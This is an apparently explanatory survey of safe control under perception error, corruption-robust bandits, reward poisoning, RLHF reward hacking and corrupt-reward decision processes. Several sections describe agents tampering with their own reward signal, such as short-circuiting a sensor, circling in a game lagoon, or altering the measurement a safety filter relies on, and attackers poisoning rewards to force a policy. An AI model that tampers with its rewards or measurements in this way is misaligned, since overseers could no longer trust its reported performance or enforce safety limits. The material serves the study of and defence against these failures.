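
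Good average accuracy is not enough for this kind of proof. Dean and Recht (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, describe an unstable system whose perception map is perfect over an interval except at one point, where it reports zero. The map's average error over the interval is zero, but a suitable route takes the system through that point. The controller then receives a reading of zero and fails to correct the system's natural drift, so the state leaves the interval and grows without limit.

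The designer therefore needs an error bound at every point, which takes much more data than bounding the average error does. In Dean and Recht's analysis, the bound on the performance lost by using a learned map shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(p+4)), where T is the number of training samples and p is the number of dimensions the camera measures. For a position on a plane, p is 2, so halving the bound takes about 64 times as much data. Each further dimension doubles that factor.

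### Staying inside a safe set

The contraction argument keeps a linear system near a known route. Many machines are nonlinear, and often the designer cares less about the route than about a line that the machine must not cross. Control barrier functions handle this case. The designer chooses a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The barrier condition is

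*rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),*

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The safety margin h may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, and at the edge it may not shrink at all. A system that starts in the safe set and always meets the condition never leaves.

Suppose a cart must not pass the 2-metre mark on a track, and its controller sets its forward speed u directly. Let h = 2 − x, where x is the cart's position in metres, and let α(h) = h. The condition becomes u ≤ 2 − x, so a cart at 1 metre may move forward at up to 1 metre per second. If another controller proposes a speed that breaks this rule, a safety filter replaces it with the nearest speed the rule allows.

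The filter requires the state x. In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) adapt it to use a measurement y instead. They assume that y = p(x) for some fixed function p (here the camera, rather than the learned map), and that each state gives a different measurement. A learned program computes an estimate x̂ from y, and the error x̂ − x lies in a known set E(y). This set can vary with y, so it could be small for a clear view and larger for an unfamiliar one.

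Ideally, the filter would find one control input that meets the barrier condition for every state consistent with y. That is hard to compute, so Dean, Taylor and colleagues check the condition at x̂ alone and demand an extra margin:

*rate of change of h + α(h) ≥ ε(y) × (L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖).*

Here ε(y) is the size of the largest error in E(y). The constants L₁, L₂ and L₃ limit how fast the parts of the barrier condition can change with the state. The last term grows with the size of the control input, because a mistake in the filter's estimate of the input's effect does more harm when the input is large. When ε(y) is zero, the condition reduces to the ordinary barrier condition.

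If the cart's estimate may be wrong by 0.4 metres, the rule becomes u ≤ 2 − x̂ − 0.4. An estimate of 1 metre now allows a speed of 0.6, which is safe even if the cart is really at 1.4 metres.

The controller's actions change the state, and the admissible set E(y) changes with it. The controller doesn't have to predict those changes, because it gets the current set from the current measurement. The error bound has to hold only inside the safe set, and the barrier condition keeps the system there.

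If the error is large, there may be no control input that meets the stricter condition. Dean, Taylor and colleagues therefore calculate the largest tolerable error at each state and use it to work out how many training images engineers need near that state. Engineers often let the filter break the condition, at a high penalty, when it has no alternative, but safety is then no longer automatically guaranteed.

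In a test on a simulated Segway with a perception program trained on 800 images, the robust filter kept the machine in its safe set and the ordinary one did not. The assumed error bound ε was 0.2, but the largest error in the robust run was 0.201, so the theorem did not strictly cover that run.

In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) drove a real Segway at 1 metre per second towards a wall of boxes. A camera system estimated the Segway's position, and they chose an error bound of 0.4 metres after comparing the camera estimates with those from a more accurate tracking system. With the ordinary filter, the Segway crossed the 2-metre limit, although its estimated position did not. With the robust filter, both the actual and estimated positions stayed behind the limit.

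Someone still has to supply E(y). *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (Sun, Musavi and colleagues, 2022) learns it from examples, using a statistical model that returns a region likely to contain the true state. The method allows for a perception program that gives the same output for two very different states. If this makes safe control impossible, the algorithm lists the outputs responsible so that an engineer can improve the program.

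### Filters from 2025 and 2026

Later work tries to tolerate larger errors without making the machine too cautious. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) uses a margin that does not require a known error bound. The margin depends on how strongly the control input affects h and on two settings that the designer tunes. The method keeps the system in the original safe set when errors are small, but guarantees only that it stays in an enlarged set when they are larger. The designer needs the error bound only to calculate which guarantee applies.

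The new filter was tested on a simulated robot in a corridor, with errors chosen to make the robot look safer than it was. An ordinary filter let the robot out of the corridor at an error level of 0.1. The new filter kept it inside up to a threshold, but with strong settings and small errors the robot stayed near the middle instead of following its route. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) adjusts the two settings while the machine is running.

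Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), in *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties*, return to the ideal of checking every possible state. They show why a single margin can rule out safe inputs, using a system with one state variable whose true value lies between 0.95 and 1.05. With no control input, the barrier condition holds at 0.95 with about 0.46 to spare, but falls short by 0.10 at 1.05. An input of 2 uses up 0.37 of the spare amount at 0.95 and adds 0.43 at 1.05, so it is safe across the whole range. The 2020 method finds no safe input because it combines worst cases that cannot occur at the same state. Tan and colleagues track which values occur together, and they allow the error set to change with the estimate and with time.

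Checking every possible state may make the machine hesitate near an obstacle. If it might be slightly to the left or slightly to the right of the obstacle's centre, no single direction is best for both cases. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) proposes a compromise. Its filter takes the worst case over all possible states for the machine's uncontrolled motion, but uses only the estimated state to calculate the effect of steering. It can check afterwards whether the chosen input is safe for every possible state. A faster version replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network, but has no formal guarantee.

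They simulated 1,000 flights for each method, in which a quadrotor had to pass an obstacle. These are some of the results at an error setting of 0.3:

| Filter | Collisions | Failed to arrive in time | Computation per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier condition | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Margin with weak settings | 15.5% | 0% | 0.51 ms |
| Margin with strong settings | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
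| Margin with adaptive settings | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| Every possible state (Tan and colleagues) | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Compromise | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Compromise with neural network | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

Rober, Jia and How also tested the neural-network version on a four-legged robot that estimated its position from its own movements. The robot underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18 per cent, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. The ordinary filter avoided two obstacles in seven of ten trials, and the new one did so in all ten. Walking made the robot's position estimate drift further, so the new filter used an error bound that grew during each trial. The researchers could set this bound because they had measured the drift beforehand and had chosen the sideways error themselves.

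### If the measurement itself is false

All the methods that read an error set from y depend on y actually measuring the current state. Suppose someone covers the cart's camera with a photograph taken from the start of the track. The perception program correctly estimates the position shown in the photograph as 0, and E(y) is the small error set for that view. If the cart is really at 1.9 metres, the filter still allows it to move forward at 1.6 metres per second. The true error of 1.9 metres is far outside E(y), but there is no way to detect this from y.

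Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, note that earlier work on barrier functions had not explored how to determine the error when an attacker alters the image. They assume that the attacker can change each number in the image by at most a fixed amount. Software for verifying neural networks then computes the range of position estimates that the original image could have produced. The filter adds the perception program's ordinary error to this range and chooses a control input designed to keep the true state safe.

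In a simulation of an aircraft taxiing along a runway, an attacker could change each number by up to 0.021. Without the filter, the attack could steer the aircraft off the runway. The filter kept it on and took about 0.03 seconds to compute each step. The guarantee holds only if the attack is small enough that the possible states don't require conflicting corrections. The later obstacle tests by Rober, Jia and How didn't meet this requirement, and the filter allowed collisions.

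The theory of attacked sensors allows arbitrarily large errors in a few readings, while GUARDIAN allows small errors in every pixel. A photograph placed over the only camera exceeds both limits because it can make every pixel wrong by a large amount.

### A learning agent in place of the controller

A designer can apply the contraction argument to rewards by replacing the camera's error with the error in an agent's observed reward, and distance from the training data with distance from behaviour whose reward someone has checked. The designer then needs to know how fast the reward error can grow with that distance, and needs an agent that stays close to the checked behaviour.

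A limit on the growth of a camera's error is plausible because nearby positions usually give similar images. A feedback channel can change much more abruptly, as when switching on the thermostat's lamp adds 5 degrees to the reading. Dean and colleagues' way of estimating S also depends on samples with known true positions. Applying it to rewards would require examples of tampering for which the true reward is known, and the estimate would miss any form of tampering that nobody had thought to sample. Dean and colleagues also point out that data collected with one controller may not represent what a new controller will observe. A learning agent faces this problem repeatedly because its policy changes as it trains.

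Even a known S does not help if the agent gains by moving away. In the car example, the error is a nuisance, and the designer picks a controller that responds weakly to it. Suppose an agent's true reward falls by 0.3 for each unit of distance from checked behaviour, while the error raises its observed reward by 0.5, the same rate of error growth as in the car example. The observed reward then rises by 0.2 per unit, so an agent that maximises it goes as far as it can. At a distance of 10, it has gained 2 points of observed reward and lost 3 points of true reward, and it may have left the region where S applies well before then.

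The designer could impose a limit from outside that keeps the agent within 0.6 of checked behaviour. If the error is at most 0.1 plus half the distance, it is then again at most 0.4. By the same algebra as for the thermostat, the agent loses at most 0.8 points per step compared with the best behaviour within the limit. This bound holds whatever the agent is trying to maximise, but the limit also rules out any better behaviour further away.

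A barrier filter can provide a limit of this kind, since it corrects unsafe actions regardless of why the agent proposed them. But it has to work from measurements that the agent cannot alter, or the agent can loosen the filter by changing the measurement y. For a robot that might cover a camera, the designer could define the safe set as all positions at least two metres from the camera, and track the robot with a separate sensor out of its reach. Distance from a camera is easy to write as a function h, but it is much less clear what h should be for a program that runs on the same computer as the code that scores it.

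## Learning from rewards when total corruption is capped

Research on corrupted rewards mostly limits the total corruption over the whole run. An attacker may change a few rewards a lot or many rewards a little, as long as the sizes of the changes add up to no more than C, the corruption budget. The theorems about attacked sensors instead limit how many readings can be false, and those about cameras limit how wrong a reading can be.

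Most of the theory concerns bandit problems. In each of T rounds, a learner picks an action and receives a reward for it. The choice has no effect on later rounds, so there are no states to track. An online shop that picks one advert to show each visitor faces roughly this problem. In the linear version, each action has d features (d is not a sensor error here), such as an advert's size and price, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner knows the features but has to work out the weights from the rewards.

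In round t, the learner observes

*clean reward + random noise + c(t), where |c(1)| + |c(2)| + … + |c(T)| ≤ C.*

Regret counts only clean rewards, so the learner gains nothing from a reward the attacker has inflated. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples of adversarial corruption: click fraud in online advertising and malicious users of a recommendation system.

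A small amount of corruption is enough to make an ordinary learner choose the worse option most of the time. Suppose a shop's advert A really earns 0.6 per showing and advert B earns 0.4. An attacker who wants the shop to show B makes A appear to earn 0.2 whenever the shop tries it. The learner soon estimates that A is worse and tries it only occasionally to check, so the attacker rarely has to corrupt a reward. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) cites a 2020 result in which an attacker forces a linear learner to take any action the attacker chooses in nearly every round, with total corruption that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T.

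### Corruption before or after the choice

Under weak corruption, the attacker fixes the errors for all actions before the learner draws one, while under strong corruption it sees the action first. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) shows that the two differ only in what counts against the budget, because a strong attacker could plan an error for each action in advance and then apply the one for the action the learner takes. The strong total, C, counts only the errors it applies. The weak total, W, counts the largest error in each round's plan, whether or not the learner takes that action.

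Suppose the shop has ten adverts, one of which earns 1 per showing while the others earn nothing. The attacker hides the good advert by making it appear to earn nothing. A strong attacker with a budget of 50 can do this for 50 showings of the good advert. All ten adverts look the same until the budget runs out, so a shop that spreads its showings evenly needs about 500 rounds to exhaust it, and shows a worthless advert in about 450 of them. A weak attacker has to corrupt the good advert's reward in every round, before it knows which advert the shop will show, so its budget of 50 runs out after 50 rounds.

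The shop gets this benefit only if it chooses at random. If it shows the adverts in a fixed order, the attacker knows when the good one will come up and can commit to corrupting only those rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that an attacker can make any learner without randomness lose as much per unit of weak budget as per unit of strong budget.

### What corruption costs

The table gives the regret that learners can guarantee in linear bandits with fixed weights, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

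| Corruption | Budget known | Budget unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, total W | d√T + √d·W | d√T + d·W |
| Strong, total C | d√T + d·C | d√T if C is at most √T, otherwise no useful bound |

The term d√T is the loss from learning with noisy rewards, which the learner incurs even without an attacker. It grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round shrinks. The other term is the loss due to corruption. Both bounds in the "known" column have matching lower bounds, so for every learner there is some problem on which it loses about that much. In the example of the ten adverts, the strong bound has a factor of d because the learner has to test each advert long enough to exhaust the corruption budget.

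He et al. reach the strong bound by changing how much each reward counts. A learner estimates the weights by fitting them to all its past rewards. One reward can shift the estimate a lot if the learner has little other evidence about similar actions, so an attacker does the most harm there. The learner therefore counts rewards from familiar actions fully and other rewards less, so that each unit of corruption adds at most a fixed amount α to the error in the estimate. A corruption budget of C then adds at most αC. Setting α to about √d/C keeps this error no larger than the error caused by noise.

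Some earlier methods had a corruption term that grew like C√T. If we ignore d, a corruption budget of C = 50 over T = 10,000 rounds would make that term 5,000, while the entire newer bound would be 100 + 50 = 150.

### When nobody knows the budget

This learner needs C as an input, and a designer usually has to guess it. If the guess is at least as large as the true total corruption, the bound holds with the guess in place of C, but if the guess is too low, the learner may lose a constant amount in every round. A natural guess is √T, which leaves the bound at about d√T.

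He et al. also prove that no learner can avoid this trade-off under strong corruption. If a learner's regret without an attacker is at most R, then corruption totalling about R/d can make its regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. For a learner with the best possible R, this threshold is about √T. Over 10,000 rounds, that is a total of 100, or an average error of 0.01 per round. A learner that performs worse on clean rewards can tolerate more corruption.

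Weak corruption is easier to handle. In *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021) run several learners side by side, each with a different guess at the total corruption, and pick one at random in each round. The attacker must commit before the draw, so it cannot single one out. The combination does about as well as the learner with the best guess. In Markov decision processes with a finite list of states, its regret grows like √T plus the true total corruption, even though it isn't told that total and the attacker may also alter the transitions between states.

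### A result from October 2026

In some problems the clean rewards change over time, for example when customers' tastes shift. Theorists study the worst case, in which an opponent picks new feature weights every round, and compare the learner with the single action that would have done best overall. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, determine how much regret strong corruption adds in this setting.

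A learner in this setting chooses at random and corrects for how often it tries each action. In the simplest case, if the shop shows an advert with probability 1/100 and earns 1, it records 100 to make up for the rounds in which it showed something else. These estimates are right on average. But a strong attacker can wait until the advert is shown and change that one reward by 1, which moves the estimate by 100. A weak attacker has to commit to a change before knowing which advert will be shown, so it would need to do this in about 100 rounds to catch the advert once.

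Liu and colleagues achieved a regret of √(d³T) + dC and left open whether d√T + dC was possible. Di and Gu prove that it is possible. Their method gives each action a radius that limits how far one corrupted reward can move the action's estimate, whichever action the learner drew. The radii never shrink, so corruption totaling C can move an estimate by at most 3C times the final radius. The method adds a term to the learner's objective that cancels an error of this size. With 100 features and a million rounds, the first term of the bound falls from 1,000,000, which is no better than losing every round, to 100,000.

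Two AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, proposed the core algorithm and the main proof strategy and carried out the derivations. Di and Gu posed the problem, guided the work and audited the proofs. The method still needs C as an input. It is also impractical when the actions form a continuous range, because it must then go through a list of actions whose length grows exponentially with d.

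### Which problems an attacker can poison cheaply

Some problems resist attack even when the learner has no special defence. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) identifies which linear Markov decision processes have this property. In a linear Markov decision process, both the rewards and the probabilities of reaching each next state are linear in known features. The attacker wants the learner to follow a target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, using total corruption that grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

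Their test is to search for a false reward function with three properties. It must make the target policy's action better than every alternative by some margin ε in every state that policy visits. It must leave the rewards for the target actions unchanged, and its weights must stay within the usual size limit. Finding the largest ε is a convex optimization problem, and an attack that needs little corruption exists if and only if that ε is positive.

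The second property limits how much corruption the attack needs. The attacker has to intervene only when the learner deviates from the target policy, and a learner whose average regret shrinks to zero deviates less and less often.

A small example shows how a problem can be robust to corruption. Suppose a shop's advert comes in half size and full size, which earn 0.4 and 0.8, and the shop's learner assumes that earnings are proportional to size. An attacker wants the shop to use the half-size version. If the attacker leaves the half-size reward at 0.4, the learner infers that the full-size version earns 0.8 and keeps going back to it, so the attacker has to keep corrupting the full-size reward. If the attacker changes the half-size reward instead, it has to do so every time the learner chooses that version. A learner that treated the two versions as unrelated would be easy to fool, because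 the attacker could make the full-size version appear to earn 0.3 a few times and the learner would mostly stop trying it.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on linear approximations of three simulated control tasks. In one, the attacker wanted a running robot to run backwards. When the test predicted that an attack would need little corruption, the learner ended up with the attacker's policy in 97 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the task. When it predicted robustness, the attack failed in 88 to 93 per cent of cases. The approximations varied from run to run, so the test could class the same task as vulnerable in one run and robust in another. The theorem does not cover the original tasks, which are not linear.

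### When the learner causes the corruption

These theorems don't require the attacker to be an outsider. In the strong model, the corruption c(t) can depend on the learner's action and on everything that has happened so far, so it can describe a lamp that warms a sensor only when the controller switches it on. However, the cap on total corruption no longer holds when a learner corrupts its own rewards.

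An illustrative regret bound is √T + C, with T = 10,000 rounds and rewards between 0 and 1. If the total corruption C is 50, regret is at most 150, or 0.015 per round. If the learner raises its own reward by a full point in every round, C is 10,000 and the bound is 10,100. Regret in this problem can't exceed 10,000 anyway, so the bound adds no information.

When a system corrupts its own reward, the total corruption tends to reach any cap, because tampering makes a bad action look good and the learner repeats it, adding to the total each time. The attacks above need little corruption because they make good actions look bad. The learner then avoids those actions, so the attacker adds less and less corruption.

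A robust learner does not detect when its corruption budget, C, is too low. Suppose heating a room really earns 0.6, and switching on the lamp really earns 0.1 but appears to earn 0.9. The designer has set C to 50. After 167 tries of each action, a total error of 50 could explain a difference of at most 50/167, or just under 0.3, between their averages. The observed difference is 0.3, so (leaving noise aside) the learner selects the lamp as the better action. If it then uses the lamp for the rest of the 10,000 rounds, it loses about 4,900 points, far more than the 150 given by the bound for C = 50.

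That learner's objective was to earn clean reward, and it treated the observed reward as evidence that could be partly false. An agent that maximises observed reward would choose the lamp even if it were given the exact size of the error.

A corruption budget is easiest to justify when corruption uses up something scarce. Someone who commits click fraud, for example, has to pay for it or risk getting caught. If the lamp's battery held only enough charge for 50 rounds, the battery would enforce the cap, and the bound would hold for a robust learner that controlled the lamp. There is no such limit when the learner can edit a file without using anything up. Other work drops the budget and ties corruption to particular states instead.

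Liu and colleagues analyse a case with no fixed corruption budget, in which the allowed error depends on the action. They study rewards that don't quite fit the learner's linear formula, and treat the mismatch as corruption. The mismatch for each action can be at most ρ times the action's shortfall, meaning how much less reward it gives than the best action. They suggest that errors could follow this pattern when designers have modelled good behaviour carefully and paid less attention to bad behaviour.

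The total corruption is then at most ρ times the regret, so the illustrative bound becomes

*regret ≤ √T + ρ × regret.*

If ρ is ½ and T is 10,000, regret is at most 200. This bound follows from the same contraction argument used to show that the car stays near its training data. In linear bandits, Liu and colleagues prove that a specialised learner keeps its regret near d√T if ρ is at most about 1/√d. If ρ is much larger, every learner's worst-case regret grows in proportion to T.

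The condition rules out tampering that makes a bad action look better than the best one, because the bad action's error would have to be larger than its shortfall in true reward, which would make ρ greater than 1. In the original thermostat example, the lamp's true reward is 3.1 points lower than heating's and its error is 5 points, so ρ would have to be at least 1.6.

### A fixed set of errors for a reward model

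A fixed corruption budget also fits language-model training poorly, even without deliberate tampering. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and its scores are used to train the language model. The reward model's mistakes aren't limited to a fixed number of answers. As training goes on, the language model finds more of them, and its scores can keep rising while its answers get worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

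*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) bounds the reward model's error separately for each answer. Its method, SignCert-PO, builds on a common training procedure that samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score to get that answer's advantage, A. Training makes an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, so an error that changes the sign of A pushes the language model in the wrong direction.

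The early layers of a reward model turn an answer into a list of numbers h, its features. The last layer multiplies them by weights w and adds them up to get the score. The admissible set consists of all last layers whose weights lie within a distance ε of w. Changing the weights by δ changes the advantage by δ·(h − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average feature list. The worst δ of a given length points straight along h − h̄, so the smallest change that can bring the advantage to zero has length

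*radius = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.*

This is the certified radius. For any smaller change to the last layer, the advantage keeps its sign.

The set of weights is fixed, but the bound on the error it allows, ε‖h − h̄‖, depends on the answer and is larger for answers with unusual features. The lamp's error had the same form, a fixed range multiplied by something the agent chooses.

SignCert-PO replaces each advantage with its worst case within the set, which is the same as multiplying it by 1 − ε/radius. Suppose ε is 0.1 and two answers both have an advantage of 0.6. The first is at a distance of 2 from the group's average features, so its radius is 0.6/2 = 0.3 and its advantage is multiplied by 2/3. The second is at a distance of 12, so its radius is 0.6/12 = 0.05 and its advantage is multiplied by −1. Training now makes the second answer less likely instead of more likely.

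Each answer gets its own worst-case last layer. Ono and colleagues also examined a single worst case for the whole objective, but this applied one penalty to all answers, whether or not their scores were reliable.

The designer chooses a fraction, such as 0.4, and the method sets ε in each batch so that this fraction of the answers has a radius below ε. The method does not measure how wrong the reward model is. The radius is exact for the last layer, but nothing guarantees that the true error is within ε.

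### What the experiments found

Ono and colleagues used a larger model in place of human judges. It labelled the reward model's training data and later compared the language model's answers with human-written ones. The table gives the percentage of these comparisons that the language model won, on summarising posts and on following general instructions.

| Task and language model | Before training | Standard method | Best rival method | SignCert-PO |
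|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings and took about as long per step as the standard method. On the instruction task, standard training made both models worse, while SignCert-PO improved them. The gain was largest with the smallest model and with little preference data, when the reward model is least reliable.

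In the summarising runs with the smallest model, the reward model's accuracy on new answers fell towards 50 per cent under the standard method, which is no better than guessing, but stayed around 60 per cent under SignCert-PO. The reward model was therefore still wrong about 40 per cent of the time under SignCert-PO, which also depended on a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. With a very small penalty, the judge's scores collapsed under SignCert-PO as well.

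The language models were small by 2026 standards. Ono and colleagues used the judge's verdicts to choose the settings for every method, so a developer without such a judge would have to choose the fraction another way.

### Errors outside the set

The set covers only small errors in the last layer. If the early layers give a false answer the same features as a true one, no change to w can reveal the mistake, because both answers always get the same score. Ono and colleagues prove that the last-layer radius is never smaller than the approximate radius for the whole reward model, so it can overstate how much error an answer's sign would survive. In their tests, the last-layer radius was still a fair guide. Its rank correlation with how often the sign survived random changes to the whole model was 0.72, where 1 means the same ordering.

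The method also uses only the sign of each advantage. If the reward model scores one answer far too high, the group's average rises, and good answers with ordinary scores can get negative advantages. Ono and colleagues list such errors in the size of scores as a limitation.

The set does not cover tampering either. If an agent changes a score after the reward model has computed it, or replaces the text that the reward model reads, the training signal can be false even when the weights w are perfectly accurate. The radius may then be large, because it measures sensitivity to the last layer's weights, not whether the score belongs to the answer the agent gave.

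## The corrupt reward decision process: an impossibility theorem and two ways around it

A corruption budget suits errors that use up a limited resource, but other faults can recur forever. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, giving it the highest possible score on every step it spends there. Their theory limits the number of places where such errors occur, but not how large an error is or how often the agent returns to it.

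### A decision process with two rewards

A corrupt reward Markov decision process has finitely many states and actions. Each state x has a true reward r(x) between 0 and 1. A corruption function k takes the state and its true reward and returns the number that the agent receives:

*o(x) = k(x, r(x)).*

In the shower, k returns 1 whatever the true reward is. In a state without a fault, k returns r(x) unchanged. The agent always knows which state it is in, but it sees the observed reward o(x), not the true reward r(x).

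The model does not depend on why the two rewards differ. In 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle in a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which scored well but lost every race. In this case, k raises the reward inside the loop. An agent that hijacks its reward channel is another case, in which the agent reaches states where k returns the maximum reward. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) points out that the framework also covers rewards inferred from a person's flawed demonstrations.

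### The mirrored environment

Suppose the designer rules nothing out, so that any true reward function and any corruption function is possible. Rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. Everitt and colleagues prove a "No Free Lunch" theorem for this case. For every policy, every starting state and every number of steps t,

*worst-case regret of the policy ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst policy.*

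A clever agent can therefore do at most twice as well as the most foolish one, by this measure.

To prove it, take any environment and build its mirror image. The mirror has the same states, actions and movements, but its true reward is r′(x) = 1 − r(x), and its corruption function is k′(x, v) = k(x, 1 − v) for any reward v. The observed reward in the mirror is

*k′(x, r′(x)) = k(x, 1 − (1 − r(x))) = k(x, r(x)),*

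which is the same as in the original. The agent has the same experiences with the same probabilities in both environments, so it also behaves in the same way.

The true rewards of the two environments add up to 1 at every step. If the agent expects a total true reward of G over t steps in the original, it expects t − G in the mirror. Let M be the highest total that any policy can expect in the original, and m the lowest. The policy that does worst in the original does best in the mirror, where it gets t − m. The agent's regret is then

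- M − G in the original, and
- (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror.

These add up to M − m, so at least one is ½(M − m) or more. We can choose the original to be the environment in which M − m is largest. That difference is then the worst-case regret of the worst policy, which completes the proof.

For example, suppose the robot must spend 100 steps either showering or baking cakes, and it observes a reward of 1 per step for both. In one environment, baking truly earns 1 per step and showering earns nothing. In the other, the true rewards are swapped. A robot that always bakes loses nothing in the first environment and 100 points in the second. A robot that tosses a coin at the start to choose between them has an expected loss of 50 in either environment, which is half the maximum loss. More time does not help, because the observed rewards are identical in both environments.

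### A limit on how many states are corrupt

Some assumption about the corruption is therefore necessary. Everitt and colleagues reject the obvious one, that observed reward always lies within some small ε of true reward, because all their examples violate it. Under that assumption, an agent that maximised observed reward would lose at most 2ε per step, by the same algebra as for the thermostat with the half-degree sensor. But in the shower example the observed reward is 1 and the true reward is 0, so ε would have to be 1, and the bound would allow the agent to lose everything.

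They instead assume that there may be some safe states where the observed reward is always correct, such as states where the robot is back in the laboratory and engineers have checked its sensors. They also assume that at most q of the remaining states, which they call risky, are corrupt. The error in a corrupt state can be any size, as in the theory of attacked sensors.

The theorem also assumes an easy environment, to show how little the preceding assumptions achieve alone. The agent can get from any state to any other and can stay wherever it likes. Good states are also common. For any number δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them, for example, have a true reward of 0.5 or more. This rules out problems where no agent could be expected to find the only good state because it is corrupt and looks worthless.

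### Why treating reward as evidence is not enough

Everitt and colleagues compare two idealised agents. One maximises observed reward. The other is Bayesian, meaning it assigns a probability to each possible environment and updates these probabilities as it learns. It maximises expected true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence, so it has no incentive to corrupt the observed reward.

Suppose there are ten risky states, with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and at most two of them are corrupt. The first agent settles in the state with an observed reward of 1. But the same observations fit an environment where the true rewards of the highest and lowest states are swapped, so the agent's state is worth 0.1 and the state that appears to be worth 0.1 is worth 1. Only those two states are corrupt, and good states are as common as before. In this environment, the agent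 loses 0.9 on every step, which is the largest possible loss.

The Bayesian agent may distrust the state that shows 1. Perhaps its initial beliefs lead it to prefer the one that shows 0.7. There is also an environment in which that state is worth 0.1 and the one that shows 0.1 is worth 1, and the agent again loses 0.9 per step. Whatever it prefers after seeing all the observed rewards, some permitted environment makes that choice as bad as possible. In general, the long-run regret per step of both agents can reach 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states. (For the Bayesian agent, the proof requires that its beliefs single out one state as best in some environment, which almost all initial beliefs do.)

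An agent that knows its rewards may be false therefore still needs a way to find out which ones are false, or a way to act that does less damage when it cannot tell.

### Learning about a state from somewhere else

An ordinary reinforcement learner finds out the reward of a state only by visiting it. If the shower inflates its own reward, no other observation ever contradicts it. The first remedy lets the agent learn about a state from elsewhere. A person in the kitchen, for example, could tell the robot that showering is worth nothing. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled reinforcement learning. (Decoupled approval, a later method, builds a similar separation into the learning algorithm.)

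In the formal model, whenever the agent is in a state x, it receives a report on the reward of a randomly chosen state x′. The report is blank if x gives no information about x′. Any report the agent receives in a corrupt state can be false. Reports in safe states are always true, and at most q of the risky states are corrupt.

The agent can then learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time if every state x′ meets at least one of two conditions:

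- the agent can receive reports on x′ in at least one safe state, or
- it can receive reports on x′ in more than 2q states.

In the first case, it uses the safe report. In the second, at most q reports are false, so a majority vote gives the right answer, as it does for five thermometers when two are faulty.

In the proof, the agent moves at random until it has received every report in every state. The bound on how long this takes is very loose. For 25 states, four actions and an average of at most five steps between any two states, it is about 330 billion steps. Once the agent knows the true rewards, it can use a standard learning method, and its average regret tends to zero. The Bayesian agent that did badly earlier also succeeds here.

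The smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. At most one is corrupt.

| Kind of agent | Reports in state 1 | Reports in state 2 | True rewards that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | (0, blank) | (blank, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

Each pair lists the rewards of state 1 and state 2, in that order. The decoupled agent gets the same pair in both states. That pair could be false only if both states were corrupt, which the assumption rules out. The ordinary agent can exclude only (1, 0), which would also require both states to be corrupt.

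With q = 1, the general condition requires three observers. This agent has only two, but they are enough here because they happen to agree. If one state had reported (0, 1) and the other (1, 1), the agent would have known that one of them was corrupt but not which.

### Where the extra reports could come from

Everitt and colleagues compare several sources of feedback. An ordinary reward signal satisfies the conditions only if there is no corruption, because the agent observes each state's reward only from that state. Stories about good and bad behaviour can describe almost any state and reach the agent in many places, so a state could realistically have more than 2q observers. A supervisor who occasionally evaluates a situation carefully can do so while the agent is in a safe state.

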